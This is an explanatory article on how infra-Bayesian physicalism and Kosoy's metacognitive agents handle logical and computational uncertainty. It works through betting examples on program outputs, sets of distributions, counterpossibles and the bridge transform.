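# Logical and computational uncertainty in infra-Bayesian physicalism

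## What it means to be uncertain about a computation

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, a short computer program can print any requested decimal digit of π, given enough time. The digit in position 10^100 is fixed, but nobody knows it because no existing computer could finish the calculation. Even someone who understands every line of the program and trusts arithmetic cannot say which of the ten digits it would print. Similarly, a chess player can know all the rules without knowing how a game would end if both sides played perfectly.

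Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, describes part of the uncertainty about computations mathematically. An agent is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them to pursue a goal. In this theory, the agent's beliefs cover the physical world and the outputs of programs together. The agent represents some of its uncertainty with sets of probability distributions, where a more conventional agent would use a single distribution. Kosoy and Appel came to logical uncertainty through a different problem, which was how an agent can reason about a world that includes the agent itself.

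### Logical omniscience

Probability theory starts from a set of possibilities and spreads a total weight of 1 over them. On the usual reading, each possibility is a complete and consistent way for things to be. Suppose a program prints a single digit, 7. This result follows from the program's text and the rules of arithmetic, so it holds in every consistent possibility. The statement "the program prints 7" therefore has probability 1, and every other digit has probability 0. Assigning 1/10 to each digit violates the rules of probability, even though it seems sensible.

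For any statements A and B, if A entails B, then B must be at least as probable as A, however long the proof. An agent that obeys this rule has in effect already drawn every consequence of its beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

A logically omniscient agent also has no reason to compute anything. A Bayesian agent learns by discarding the possibilities that an observation rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. If a logically omniscient agent runs a program and sees a 7, it discards nothing, because the program already outputs 7 in every possibility it considers. A real agent may have to run the program for a week to learn the result.

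*Computable Bayesian Epistemology* raises related worries, such as whether anyone is really expected to revise infinitely many beliefs exactly with each new piece of evidence. It traces these worries to the fact that people, animals and AI systems have a bounded capacity to reason, and there is good reason to think that bounded agents cannot do what Bayesianism prescribes. Bayesian models are nevertheless gaining ground in the behavioural sciences. Many cognitive scientists account for the bounds by assuming that some model of computation, such as a Turing machine, underlies the reasoning.

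One repair is to include possibilities that are mathematically false. For a program that prints one digit, the agent can consider ten possibilities, one for each digit, even though nine of them are false. It can spread its weight over all ten, then rule out the other nine if it runs the program and sees a 7. Kosoy and Appel do this on a larger scale, with possibilities that specify the outputs of many programs at once. The repair does not settle how much weight each possibility should get. For a digit of π, 1/10 each seems natural. For a program that searches for a counterexample to an open conjecture, there is no such symmetry between the possible outcomes, so any exact number would be partly invented.

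### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Economists call uncertainty without definite probabilities Knightian, after Frank Knight. Kosoy and Appel's theory represents it as a set of probability distributions with no weighting among them. To prepare for the worst, the agent finds each option's largest expected loss across the set, then chooses the option for which that loss is smallest. In Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Kosoy compares this to imagining an adversary, usually called Murphy, who picks the distribution.

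Suppose somebody draws one at random from a large batch of programs that each print either 0 or 1. The agent has run none of them and knows only that between 30 and 60 percent print 1. It can bet on 0 or 1, losing $100 if it is wrong and nothing if it is right, or pay $48 to avoid betting.

| Choice | Loss if the output is 1 | Loss if the output is 0 | Expected loss if 45% print 1 | Worst expected loss |
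|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 1 | 0 | 100 | 55 | 70 |
| Bet on 0 | 100 | 0 | 45 | 60 |
| Pay to stay out | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

If the agent bets on 1, Murphy chooses the distribution in which only 30 percent of the programs print 1, so the expected loss is $70. If the agent bets on 0, Murphy chooses the one in which 60 percent print 1, and the expected loss is $60. Staying out costs $48 whatever Murphy does, so an agent following the worst-case rule stays out. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets would not help, because the expected loss would be $50 under every distribution in the set.

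An agent that averaged over the set would arrive at 45 percent, bet on 0 and expect to lose $45. If the true share is 45 percent, the cautious agent's $48 payment is $3 more than that expected loss. If the true share is 60 percent, the cautious agent still pays $48, but the averaging agent's expected loss rises to $60.

The example depends on using a batch of programs. A single named program has a fixed output, so the accurate distribution puts probability 1 on that output, and the range from 0.3 to 0.6 would exclude that distribution. An agent that knows nothing about the program must use the range from 0 to 1 to be sure that its set contains the accurate distribution. Either bet then has a worst expected loss of $100.

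Filan asked Kosoy what would be lost by averaging. Her main answer was that any average leads back to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which in general has guarantees only for environments that the agent's prior (its starting beliefs) already covers. She and Filan discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. It has several hypotheses about the bits on even days, and one of them is correct. It knows nothing about the odd days, so it treats those bits as fair coin tosses, when in fact only a third of them are ones. Kosoy's point is that this error can make the agent fail to learn the even days too. Each hypothesis covers the whole sequence, so one that is wrong about the even days may gain probability because it happens to fit the odd days better. An agent that uses a set of distributions can leave the odd-day probabilities unspecified. As long as the real environment is in the set, the agent does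 at least as well, in expectation, as the worst case it calculated.

### Contributions and ultradistributions

The theory's definitions use a slightly looser version of a probability distribution, called a contribution. A belief about a program that outputs either 0 or 1 can be written as a pair (a, b), where a is the weight on output 1 and b is the weight on output 0. Both weights must be non-negative, and they add up to exactly 1 in a probability distribution but at most 1 in a contribution. On a graph, the contributions fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the distributions form its sloping edge.

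An ultradistribution is a set Θ of contributions that meets four conditions. It is closed, so that it includes its own boundary. It is convex: if two contributions belong to it, so does every mixture of them. It is downward closed, which means that anyone who takes a member and reduces a or b, without going below zero, gets another member. And it contains at least one full distribution. The agent values a loss L at its maximum over the set:

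Θ(L) = max { a·L(1) + b·L(0) : (a, b) in Θ }

The beliefs in the betting example lie on the sloping edge from (0.3, 0.7) to (0.6, 0.4). Adding every point that can be reached by removing weight from them gives a five-sided region with corners (0, 0), (0.6, 0), (0.6, 0.4), (0.3, 0.7) and (0, 0.7). In this region, the loss is 100a for a bet on 0, at most 60, and 100b for a bet on 1, at most 70. The fee comes to 48(a + b), at most 48. These maximums match the table, so filling in the region has changed no decision. It cannot change one when losses are zero or more, because removing weight never raises the total loss and so Murphy gains nothing from the added points.

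A total weight below 1 is useful when the agent sets some possibilities aside. Suppose it considers only the case where the program prints 1. From (0.6, 0.4) it keeps (0.6, 0), and from (0.3, 0.7) it keeps (0.3, 0). Ordinary conditioning would rescale both to (1, 0), losing the fact that the first distribution gave this case twice the weight the second did. Kosoy and Appel do not rescale. Because the set is downward closed, it already contains (0.6, 0), which lies below (0.6, 0.4), so the agent only has to pick out the members that put no weight on output 0. The resulting set is an ultracontribution, a wider class of set that need not contain a full distribution.

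Missing weight counts as a loss of zero, which is the best possible outcome when losses cannot be negative. An ultradistribution therefore has to contain a full distribution. Otherwise, the agent would value a guaranteed loss of $48 at less than $48.

The formula takes the maximum because it again applies the worst-case rule, and the worst loss is the largest. In their earlier work, Kosoy and Appel used utilities, where more is better, so they took the minimum and called the corresponding objects infradistributions. They describe the switch to losses as a change of notation that doesn't affect the decision theory.

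### An agent inside the world it models

Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains the agent. As far as Kosoy knows, the name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Classical models avoid the problem by drawing a permanent boundary between the agent and its environment, with actions going out and observations coming in. The best known is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which weighs all computable hypotheses about what it will observe and favours those with short descriptions. Such an agent has to state each hypothesis as a prediction of its own observations. The laws of physics describe particles and fields, so the agent must add bridge rules that translate these into observations, such as the pixel values of its camera.

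Bridge rules are long, which is a problem for a method that favors short hypotheses, and they distort what the agent treats as simple. Kosoy's example in Filan's interview is a towel thrown over the camera. "All pixels are black" is a very short description in the agent's terms, so the hypothesis that physics holds until all pixels go black, and then a constant of nature changes, is barely longer than physics alone. The agent has to take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss it at once, because in physical terms a towel over one particular camera is a complicated event with no special standing. Evolution explains how a reasoner came to exist, but an agent whose hypotheses all begin with its own observations cannot ask that question. Kosoy and Appel's agent instead starts from a description of the world as seen from outside and searches it for places where its own source code is running.

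An agent that is part of the world cannot hold a full model of it, because the agent's memory is only a small piece of the world and a complete description would have to include itself. Other predictors add to the difficulty. In Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory, a predictor called Omega forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on the forecast. If Omega does this by simulating the agent, the agent cannot also simulate Omega, because the two simulations would create an infinite loop. On AXRP (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism, the broader theory of sets and worst cases that the physicalist version builds on, solves Newcomb's problem and a large class of similar problems in a fully formal way.

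Learning theorists call a situation nonrealizable when the truth is not among the hypotheses the learner considers. Kosoy argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that every realistic agent is in this situation. The agent must be able to plan with its hypotheses, so they have to be fairly easy to compute, but the real world doesn't have to be. Unlimited computing power doesn't solve the problem either. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI. A set of distributions can describe only the part of the world that the agent understands and leave the rest to Murphy.

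Some of the agent's uncertainty is purely logical. If the world is computable, some program describes it exactly. An agent that had found this program could still have far too little computing power to run it, and would then be uncertain only about the program's outputs. However, Kosoy told Filan that physicalism adds nothing about logical uncertainty as such. In her account, infra-Bayesianism handles logical uncertainty to some extent, and handles it better when the agent also has a computer to run programs on. Physicalism applies the resulting notion of logical uncertainty to naturalized induction.

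### Origin and name

Infra-Bayesianism began as an attempt to analyse reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) without assuming that the learner's hypotheses include the true environment. Decision theorists and economists had worked with sets of probabilities long before, and Kosoy credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with an update rule equivalent to the one she and Appel use. She says that she and Appel contributed the mathematical language of convex sets, the connection to reinforcement learning and the treatment of Newcomb's problem. The physicalist theory followed in late 2021.

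Infra-Bayesian physicalism is now also called Formal Computational Realism. Kosoy recorded the change in an undated note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, without giving a reason. Marcus Ogren still used the old name in the title of *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in April 2025, so the change probably came later, though a title is weak evidence for a date. Kosoy probably changed the name because "physicalism" is an odd label for the theory, which Ogren describes as a formal version of computationalist metaphysics, the view that something exists if a particular computation is instantiated anywhere in the universe. Kosoy also renamed a proposal for aligning AI that builds on the theory, from Physicalist Superimitation to Computational Superimitation.

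## Infra-Bayesian physicalism: sets of beliefs over possible outputs of programs

Kosoy and Appel give their agent a finite list of programs, R, and a finite set of symbols that a program can output, Σ. A computational universe is an assignment of one output symbol to each program in R. The set of all computational universes is Γ = Σ^R, the set of functions from R to Σ. With n programs and k symbols, Γ has k^n elements.

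If two programs, P and Q, each output yes or no, then Γ has four elements: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no, with P's output first. With ten such programs Γ would have 1,024 elements, and with a hundred it would have about 10^30. A program with a longer output is treated as several programs. For example, a program that prints a three-digit number becomes three programs, one for each digit.

### Assignments that cannot be true

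P and Q have fixed outputs, so only one of the four assignments is correct. The other three are counterpossibles, computational universes in which some program's output differs from its actual output. If Q's code runs P and returns its answer, for example, anyone who reads the code can rule out yes-no and no-yes. Both are still in Γ, because its elements are only tables of outputs, and Kosoy and Appel apply no logical test to them.

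If Γ contained only the correct assignment, the agent would be logically omniscient again. It would also be unable to make decisions in the way the theory requires. To compare two actions, the agent supposes in turn that its own code outputs each one, although the code will output only one of them.

Counterpossibles also help the agent work out which programs the physical world runs. Kosoy told Filan that the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different under different outputs of that program. An agent that considers only the true output of "2 + 2" has nothing to compare it with, so it must conclude that every universe runs this sum. The bridge transform, which makes this comparison, therefore needs beliefs that leave some outputs open.

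### Four beliefs about P and Q

On Γ, a contribution has four weights, one for each computational universe. Each belief below is a set of contributions.

The set of all contributions represents total ignorance. If the agent knows only that P and Q agree, it keeps the contributions that put no weight on yes-no or no-yes. If it has run P and seen it output yes, but knows nothing else, it keeps those that put no weight on no-yes or no-no.

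If the belief is that P outputs yes with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the weights on yes-yes and yes-no can total at most 0.7. The weights on no-yes and no-no can also total at most 0.7, because the probability that P outputs no is also between 0.3 and 0.7. There is no separate lower limit, because the set is downward closed. The belief doesn't restrict Q.

The table shows the worst expected loss, in dollars, of three bets that each lose $100 if wrong and nothing if right. The last two rows combine beliefs.

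| Belief | Bet that P outputs yes | Bet that Q outputs yes | Bet that P and Q agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ignorance | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| P and Q agree | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| P outputs yes with probability 0.3 to 0.7 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| P has output yes | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| P and Q agree, and P outputs yes with probability 0.3 to 0.7 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| P and Q agree, and P has output yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

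Together, the agreement between P and Q and P's output leave only the possibility that both programs output yes, so the agent knows Q's output without having run Q. Neither fact alone makes a bet on Q any safer.

Because P is a single named program, the accurate distribution gives its actual output probability 1, which is outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7. If P outputs no, a bet on yes loses $100, although the agent calculated a worst expected loss of $70. The agent might still use the range if it had run many similar programs and knew roughly how often they output yes, but it could not rely on the worst case it calculated.

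All of these sets are infinite, but a computer can store each as a short list of points. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes working agents that store only the points of a set that can affect a worst case, much as a polygon can be stored by its corners. That work is about reinforcement learning and does not use Γ, but the same method works here. The set for total ignorance about P and Q needs four points, each with weight 1 on a single computational universe. The set for the range from 0.3 to 0.7 needs eight points, each with weight 0.7 on a universe where P gives one output and 0.3 on a universe where P gives the other.

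### Learning a mathematical fact

A fact about programs corresponds to the subset F of Γ containing the computational universes in which the fact holds. For example, "P outputs yes" corresponds to the subset containing yes-yes and yes-no. To learn F, the agent discards every contribution that puts any weight outside F. Kosoy and Appel write ⊤_F for the set of all contributions on F, so learning F turns a belief Θ about Γ into Θ ∩ ⊤_F.

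If a Bayesian starts with weight 1/4 on each computational universe, learning that P and Q agree eliminates half the weight, and conditioning rescales the rest to 1. An agent that starts in total ignorance doesn't need to rescale, because its set already contains distributions in which P and Q always agree, and these keep their full weight.

The set-based agent's beliefs do lose weight when they include definite limits on probabilities. If the agent thinks that P outputs yes with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and P then outputs yes, the surviving contributions have a total weight of at most 0.7. With only one hypothesis, this doesn't affect the agent's choices, because every loss shrinks in the same proportion. With several, each hypothesis's surviving weight determines how much it counts.

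Suppose the agent gives each of two hypotheses a prior probability of 1/2. (Kosoy and Appel use an ordinary probability distribution over hypotheses and keep Knightian uncertainty inside each one.) Under hypothesis A, P outputs yes with probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and Q always agrees with P. Under hypothesis B, P outputs yes with probability at most 0.2, and Q always differs from P. The agent runs P, which outputs yes. Hypothesis A now allows a probability of up to 0.7 that both programs output yes, and hypothesis B allows up to 0.2 that P outputs yes and Q outputs no. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.35 and 0.10. A $100 bet that Q outputs yes therefore has a worst expected loss of $10, against $35 for a bet on no. The agent chooses as a Bayesian would at odds of 7 to 2 in favour of yes.

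If P's output had been impossible under a hypothesis, the only remaining contribution would have zero weight. The hypothesis would then assign zero loss to every action, so it would not affect the choice.

Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.14 shows that this way of learning is compatible with the bridge transform. The agent can learn F before or after working out which facts about programs the physical world settles. The results match, provided that an agent that learns F afterward also removes the computational universes outside F from those facts. The proposition also shows that the agent can delete the excluded universes from Γ. After P outputs yes, for example, the agent can work with a Γ that contains only yes-yes and yes-no.

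The agent uses the same intersection to suppose something it has not learned. In Filan's interview, Kosoy described the counterfactual in which a program outputs 0 as the subset of contributions that give the other output probability zero. Supposing that P outputs yes therefore gives the same set as learning that it does. Once an agent has learned that P outputs yes, it can no longer usefully ask what would follow if P had output no, because only the contribution with zero weight would be left.

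### Programs that depend on other programs

Suppose again that Q runs P and returns P's answer, and that the agent knows this. Q's output is then a function of P's, so Q adds nothing to the agent's uncertainty. Kosoy and Appel prove in Proposition 2.15 that the agent can form its beliefs over just P's two possible outputs, yes and no, apply the bridge transform there, and fill in Q's output whenever it needs it. The result is the same as if it had included Q from the start.

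With ten independent yes-or-no programs and ten more whose outputs depend on them, Γ would have 2^20 elements, or about a million. Leaving out the dependent programs reduces this to 2^10, or 1,024.

The agent can leave out a program only if its hypothesis already includes the dependence. If Q computes the same thing as P by a different method, and nobody has proved them equivalent, the agent has to keep all four computational universes. A logically omniscient agent could leave out every program, since a fixed output is a function that depends on nothing. The size of Γ after this simplification therefore roughly measures how much the agent does not know about the programs.

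### Connecting programs to the physical world

A physicalist hypothesis consists of a finite set Φ (capital phi) of physical states and an ultradistribution Θ on Γ × Φ, the set of all pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. Each physical state can describe a whole history of the universe, so Φ need not contain a separate state for every moment. In the examples so far, the agent has ignored the physical half of each pair.

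Each hypothesis can have its own Φ. One might describe the world in terms of tennis balls and people, and another in terms of quantum fields. All hypotheses share the same Γ, which is one reason Kosoy and Appel define the agent's losses in terms of programs. Kosoy explained to Filan that a physicalist agent that wanted paperclips would first need a model of physics in which it could define them. It would then want the world to run computations that simulate a universe full of paperclips under that model.

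Now suppose a computer runs P and shows the answer on a screen, so that Φ has two states, "screen shows yes" and "screen shows no". Γ × Φ then has eight elements. If the computer is reliable, the hypothesis allows weight on only the four in which the screen matches P's output. The agent can be certain of this match even if it knows nothing about P or what the screen will show. In Kosoy's account, the agent uses this connection, which she calls entanglement, to infer which computations are running. Supposing that P outputs yes changes what the screen can show, while supposing the same of Q does not, so the agent has evidence that this world runs P and none that it runs Q.

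The connection can also be imperfect. Suppose the screen shows P's true output with probability 0.9, and the agent otherwise knows nothing about P. It can bet $100 on either output or pay $48 to stay out. If it must decide without looking at the screen, it pays the $48, because either bet could lose $100. If the screen shows yes, the agent multiplies each option's loss by 0.9 in the universes where P outputs yes and by 0.1 in those where P outputs no, then takes the larger figure. This gives $10 for betting on yes, $90 for betting on no and $43.20 for staying out, so the agent bets on yes.

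Strictly, Kosoy and Appel's agent chooses a policy in advance instead of revising its beliefs as it goes along. A policy is a complete plan for what to do after every possible observation. In this example, the agent makes the same choice as it would by revising its beliefs. If it plans to bet on whatever the screen shows, it has a 10 percent chance of losing $100 whether P outputs yes or no. This expected loss of $10 is lower than that of any other plan.

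A planet's position next June is evidence about the output of a program that calculates its orbit, even if no computer runs the program, as long as the agent's hypothesis connects the two. The agent doesn't need to know the right connection at the start. Kosoy told Filan that the prior should allow for many possible connections, or none, and that the agent then narrows these possibilities down by observation. She would favour hypotheses with short descriptions. The 2021 theory does not explicitly define such a prior, though she thought it would not be hard to construct one by adapting AIXI's prior.

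Kosoy and Appel have the agent apply the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and then combine the results, because blending the hypotheses first can hide how the physical world depends on a program's output. Suppose that under one hypothesis a lamp is on exactly when P outputs yes, and under another it is on exactly when P outputs no. Under either hypothesis, the lamp's state depends on P's output, so the physical world runs P. If the agent first blends the two in equal parts over the same Φ, the resulting set contains a distribution in which P outputs yes and another in which P outputs no, and in both the lamp is on half the time. The agent can then no longer conclude that the world runs P.

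### The agent's computer

The agent also has a computer on which it can run the programs in R. Kosoy and Appel define a destiny as a complete sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed final time. They link destinies to Γ by a consistency relation C, which holds between a destiny and a computational universe when the computer's answers in the destiny match the programs' outputs in that universe.

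For example, one action might be the command to run P, and the next observation might be the computer's answer. A destiny in which the agent runs P and sees yes is consistent with yes-yes and yes-no. If the agent runs Q instead and sees yes, the destiny is consistent with yes-yes and no-yes. A destiny in which the agent runs P twice and gets different answers is consistent with no computational universe. C does not specify whether the actions in a destiny are ones the agent would choose. Kosoy and Appel also leave open how the computer works, so that the theory can apply to any machine for which somebody can specify which answers match which outputs.

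The relation protects the agent's ability to learn. Kosoy pointed out to Filan that an agent whose computer may have bugs cannot draw firm conclusions from its output. The theory allows hypotheses in which the computer fails, but when the agent evaluates a policy, it assumes that its code will follow the policy only after histories in which the computer's answers have been correct. Suppose the agent plans to bet on Q after seeing P output yes. In the universe no-no, a yes from P would have to be a computer error, so the plan imposes no condition on what the agent's code does after that output.

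### The agent's own choices as unknown outputs

The agent's source code is also a program, which takes a history of past actions and observations and outputs the next action. For every possible history h, Kosoy and Appel include in R the program that runs the agent's code G on h. If writing an action takes more than one symbol, they include one program for each symbol. Each element of Γ therefore contains an account of what the agent would do in every situation, and at most one of these accounts is right.

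This requires the agent to know its own code. Kosoy told Filan that this is easy to arrange by quining, a standard technique that lets a program produce its own text. The agent can know its code without knowing what it will do, just as it can have the text of P without knowing what P outputs.

Suppose the list consists of P, Q and one decision by the agent, whether to accept or decline an offer. Γ now contains eight universes. To evaluate accepting, the agent intersects its beliefs with the four universes in which its code outputs "accept", and to evaluate declining, it uses the other four.

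The comparison can go wrong if the agent assigns a definite probability to its own choice. Suppose accepting costs $20, declining costs $50, and the agent's only hypothesis says it will accept with probability exactly 0.9. If the agent supposes that it accepts, the remaining weight is 0.9 and the expected loss is $18. If it supposes that it declines, the remaining weight is 0.1 and the expected loss is only $5, because the missing weight counts as no loss. The agent therefore declines and pays $50. If it were totally uncertain about its own choice, both options would keep their full weight, the losses would be $20 and $50, and it would accept. For this reason, Kosoy and Appel make the agent totally uncertain about its own policy when they translate a conventional hypothesis about an agent and its environment into their framework.

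The agent can also use its code to work out what it should expect to see. In an example Kosoy gave Filan, the agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It considers the program that runs its code on the input "red room" and outputs which hand to raise. If the state of the physical world depends on that output, the world contains the agent looking at a red room. The hypothesis needs no separate rule to translate physical states into the agent's observations.

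Kosoy and Appel add another restriction to deal with false memories. Somebody could run the agent's code on a history that never happened, such as one in which the agent took an action it would not take. If the agent had to allow for this whenever it looked back on its past, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. They therefore apply a policy only to histories that the agent has lived through step by step, meaning that the physical world has also run its code on every earlier part of the history. Sleep does not interrupt such a history, because the sequence of actions and observations continues from where it stopped. They called this definition tentative because they had proved only one result in support of it.

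### Do counterpossibles make sense?

Philosophers and decision theorists have long disagreed about what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. The most recent criticism targets functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017. An agent following this theory asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave one output or another. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that it is not well posed to ask what would happen if a program returned something it does not return, and that functional decision theory therefore cannot be properly formalised. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves described how to work out what would happen under each output as perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory.

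If P halts and outputs yes, a formal theory of arithmetic can prove this by following the program step by step. Adding the assumption that P outputs no then produces a contradiction, and in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction. The assumption therefore implies both that the screen shows no and that it shows yes.

Kosoy and Appel avoid the contradiction because their agent looks up which physical states its hypothesis pairs with each table of outputs, instead of deriving consequences from a counterpossible. The reliable-screen hypothesis pairs the tables in which P outputs "no" with a screen that shows "no". This pairing is well defined even if P really outputs "yes".

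This answers the charge that such counterfactuals cannot be formalised, but it doesn't explain why one pairing should be better than another. Suppose P really outputs yes. Under one hypothesis the screen shows whatever P outputs, and under another it shows yes regardless. Both fit a screen that shows yes, and running P again cannot distinguish them, because P never outputs no. The agent has to rely on evidence from other programs and on its preference for simple hypotheses. If it has seen the same computer run a thousand programs correctly, it can explain what it saw with the rule "the screen shows the output of whatever program is running", which is much shorter than a list of a thousand unrelated answers. The case for the theory's counterpossibles thus depends heavily on the simplicity prior, which Kosoy and Appel had yet to define.

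### Finite lists and later versions

Kosoy and Appel assume that everything in the 2021 theory is finite, including the programs, symbols, physical states, actions, observations and time steps. They describe this as a simplification they intend to drop. Every element of Γ assigns an output even to programs that never halt, which have no output in reality.

A finite Γ can still be very large. If an agent has two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, and makes three decisions, it could face 21 histories when it acts. Its own code then contributes 21 programs to the list, and those alone give Γ 2^21 elements, or about two million. The theory defines beliefs over such a set but doesn't provide a practical way to compute with them.

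The later *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* keeps the idea of a joint belief about programs and physics, though it calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". Kosoy had given Filan a sketch of this approach. Quantum mechanics gives a probability for each result of a measurement, but some measurements cannot be made together. Her hypothesis fixes the probabilities for each measurement separately and leaves the correlations between them open. An agent could treat P and Q the same way, giving each an even chance of outputting yes while allowing any probability from 0 to 1 that they agree.

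Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* offers new definitions that address a different part of the theory, its requirement that an agent can never prefer the world to run fewer programs.

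## Metacognitive agents: learning about programs by running them

The simplest way for an agent to find out what P and Q output is to run them. Kosoy's approach to logical uncertainty relies mainly on this. She gives a learning agent a computer and lets it experiment on programs the same way it experiments on the outside world. She originally called the design Turing reinforcement learning, because it connects a reinforcement learner to a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. By the time she wrote *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she had renamed it the metacognitive agent, because the old name suggested an environment that the agent can safely learn by trial and error, and she wanted to cover environments where some mistakes are permanent.

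Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that physicalism started from this design and uses the design's notion of logical uncertainty without adding to it. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel's 2021 article, added the bridge transform. How well the theory handles logical uncertainty therefore depends mostly on how well a metacognitive agent can learn about programs.

### The internal interface

A metacognitive agent has two interfaces. It uses the external one to act on the world and receive observations, like any reinforcement learner, and the internal one to send programs to a computer and receive their outputs. Kosoy calls the learning part of the agent the core and the computer the envelope. The envelope has most of the computing power, and the core treats it as part of its environment.

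To use the internal interface, the core chooses a program and a limit on its running time. The envelope runs the program and returns its output, if it produces any within that limit. The core then discards every contribution that puts weight on a different output. If one of the core's hypotheses connects this program to the outside world, the same step changes what the core expects to observe there. The core can then act or choose another program.

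In conventional reinforcement learning, each hypothesis is either in the prior or not, so the designers decide in advance how the agent will use its computing power. A metacognitive agent can consider an incomplete hypothesis, such as "the tides follow the output of program T", before it has run T, and decide later whether running T is worth the time.

The prior already includes the rule that a program gives consistent answers, and the designers could build in more about how programs work. But Kosoy doubts they could build in anything nearly as strong as the ability to prove theorems about programs in formal arithmetic and still have an even remotely practical agent.

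In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy illustrates the agent's beliefs with lambda terms, the expressions of a minimal programming language called the lambda calculus. Two terms are equivalent if the language's rules of computation can turn one into the other, as they can with "2 + 2" and "4". The agent is uncertain which terms are equivalent. A Bayesian agent could assign probabilities to the possible answers and have a separate model of the outside world for each. Beliefs made of sets of distributions cannot always be split this way, so the agent needs a single joint belief about programs and the world. It can recover its beliefs about programs by ignoring the part about the world.

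A metacognitive agent can change its beliefs about the world without observing anything. If it runs T overnight, its tide forecast may be different in the morning. Abram Demski, who works on the same questions, has defended radical probabilism, the view that a rational person's beliefs can change without any evidence to account for it, for example after sleeping on a problem. Kosoy replied that a metacognitive agent would seem to do this to someone who saw only its beliefs about physics, because that person would miss the evidence from mathematics. Demski accepted the comparison but wanted a more general theory that describes every rational revision without specifying the hidden source of evidence.

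### An expensive program and a cheap one

Demski suggested a way for an agent to learn about programs that take too long for it to run. It could test ways of reasoning on faster programs, then rely on those methods for the slower ones. Kosoy thought the idea had merit and described how a metacognitive agent could carry it out without formal logic. In her example, a short program, P1, is slow to run, and a long program, P2, gives the same outputs quickly.

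Suppose a machine displays an 18-digit number once a day. One second later, a lamp lights up if the number is prime. Within that second, the agent must either bet on the lamp, losing $100 if it is wrong, or pay $48 to stay out. P1 tries every divisor up to the square root of the number. It is only 100 bits long, but it may need a billion divisions, which take the envelope ten seconds. P2 uses more advanced number theory. It is 1,000 bits long and finishes in a thousandth of a second.

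Let H1 be the hypothesis that the lamp shows the output of P1, and H2 the hypothesis that it shows the output of P2. Both are true, but H1 is much easier to learn. If half of the displayed numbers are prime, a wrong program predicts the lamp correctly about half the time, so each day eliminates about half of the wrong candidates. There are 2^100 texts of 100 bits, so the agent can find P1 in about 100 days. It would need about 1,000 days to find P2 in the same way.

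After 100 days the agent knows H1 but can't profit from it, because P1 may deliver its answer nine seconds too late. When it has to bet, the agent is still totally ignorant of P1's output for that day's number. Either bet has a worst-case expected loss of $100, so the agent pays the $48.

The envelope is idle for the rest of the day, so the agent can use this time to run P1 and possible replacements, such as P2, on the same numbers and compare the outputs. This tests a purely mathematical hypothesis, M, that P1 and P2 always agree. M is about as complex as P2, because it contains P2's text, so the agent needs about 1,000 comparisons. At ten seconds each, they take less than three hours. H1 and M together imply H2, so from then on the agent can run P2 and bet in time.

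| What the agent has learned | Days watching the lamp | Comparisons between programs | Can it bet in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 100 | 0 | No |
| H2, from the lamp alone | 1,000 | 0 | Yes |
| H1 and M | 100 | 1,000 | Yes |

The agent generalises from the numbers it has tried, without ever proving M. This requires a prior that gives some weight to hypotheses like M, which cover all numbers at once. If its only hypothesis were total ignorance, it would learn nothing about the next number from a thousand successful comparisons.

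The table counts samples and leaves out the work of searching for P2. There are 2^1,000 texts of that length, far too many for any computer to try them all. Spare computing time therefore helps only if the agent's hypotheses about programs have enough structure for it to search them quickly. Kosoy's proposals involving query learning and string machines are meant to provide that structure.

The order of the two kinds of learning doesn't matter. An agent that had compared primality tests before anyone switched on the machine could bet well as soon as it had learned H1. In Demski's chess example, a player who understands the rules should be limited by thinking time rather than by a lack of games. Kosoy pointed out that the player still has to learn the rules from some kind of experience.

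### Counting mathematical and physical samples separately

Kosoy proposes a general standard based on this example. If a true hypothesis combines a purely mathematical part M with a part H about the world, the agent should learn it once it has enough mathematical samples for the complexity of M and enough physical samples for the complexity of H. Here, a hypothesis with a lower prior probability is more complex.

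If C(M) and C(H) stand for the two complexities, the standard has the form

m ≥ f(C(M)) and n ≥ g(C(H)),

where m is the number of mathematical samples, n is the number of physical samples, and f and g are functions that a full theory would have to supply. In the lamp example, f and g leave the complexity in bits unchanged, so the agent needs 1,000 mathematical samples and 100 physical ones. Difficult mathematics then doesn't increase the number of physical samples, which matters when observations are slow, costly or dangerous to collect.

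Here, an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact, which is the sense Kosoy uses in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. An agent that keeps paying $48 a day has not learned H1 and M, however confident it is of both.

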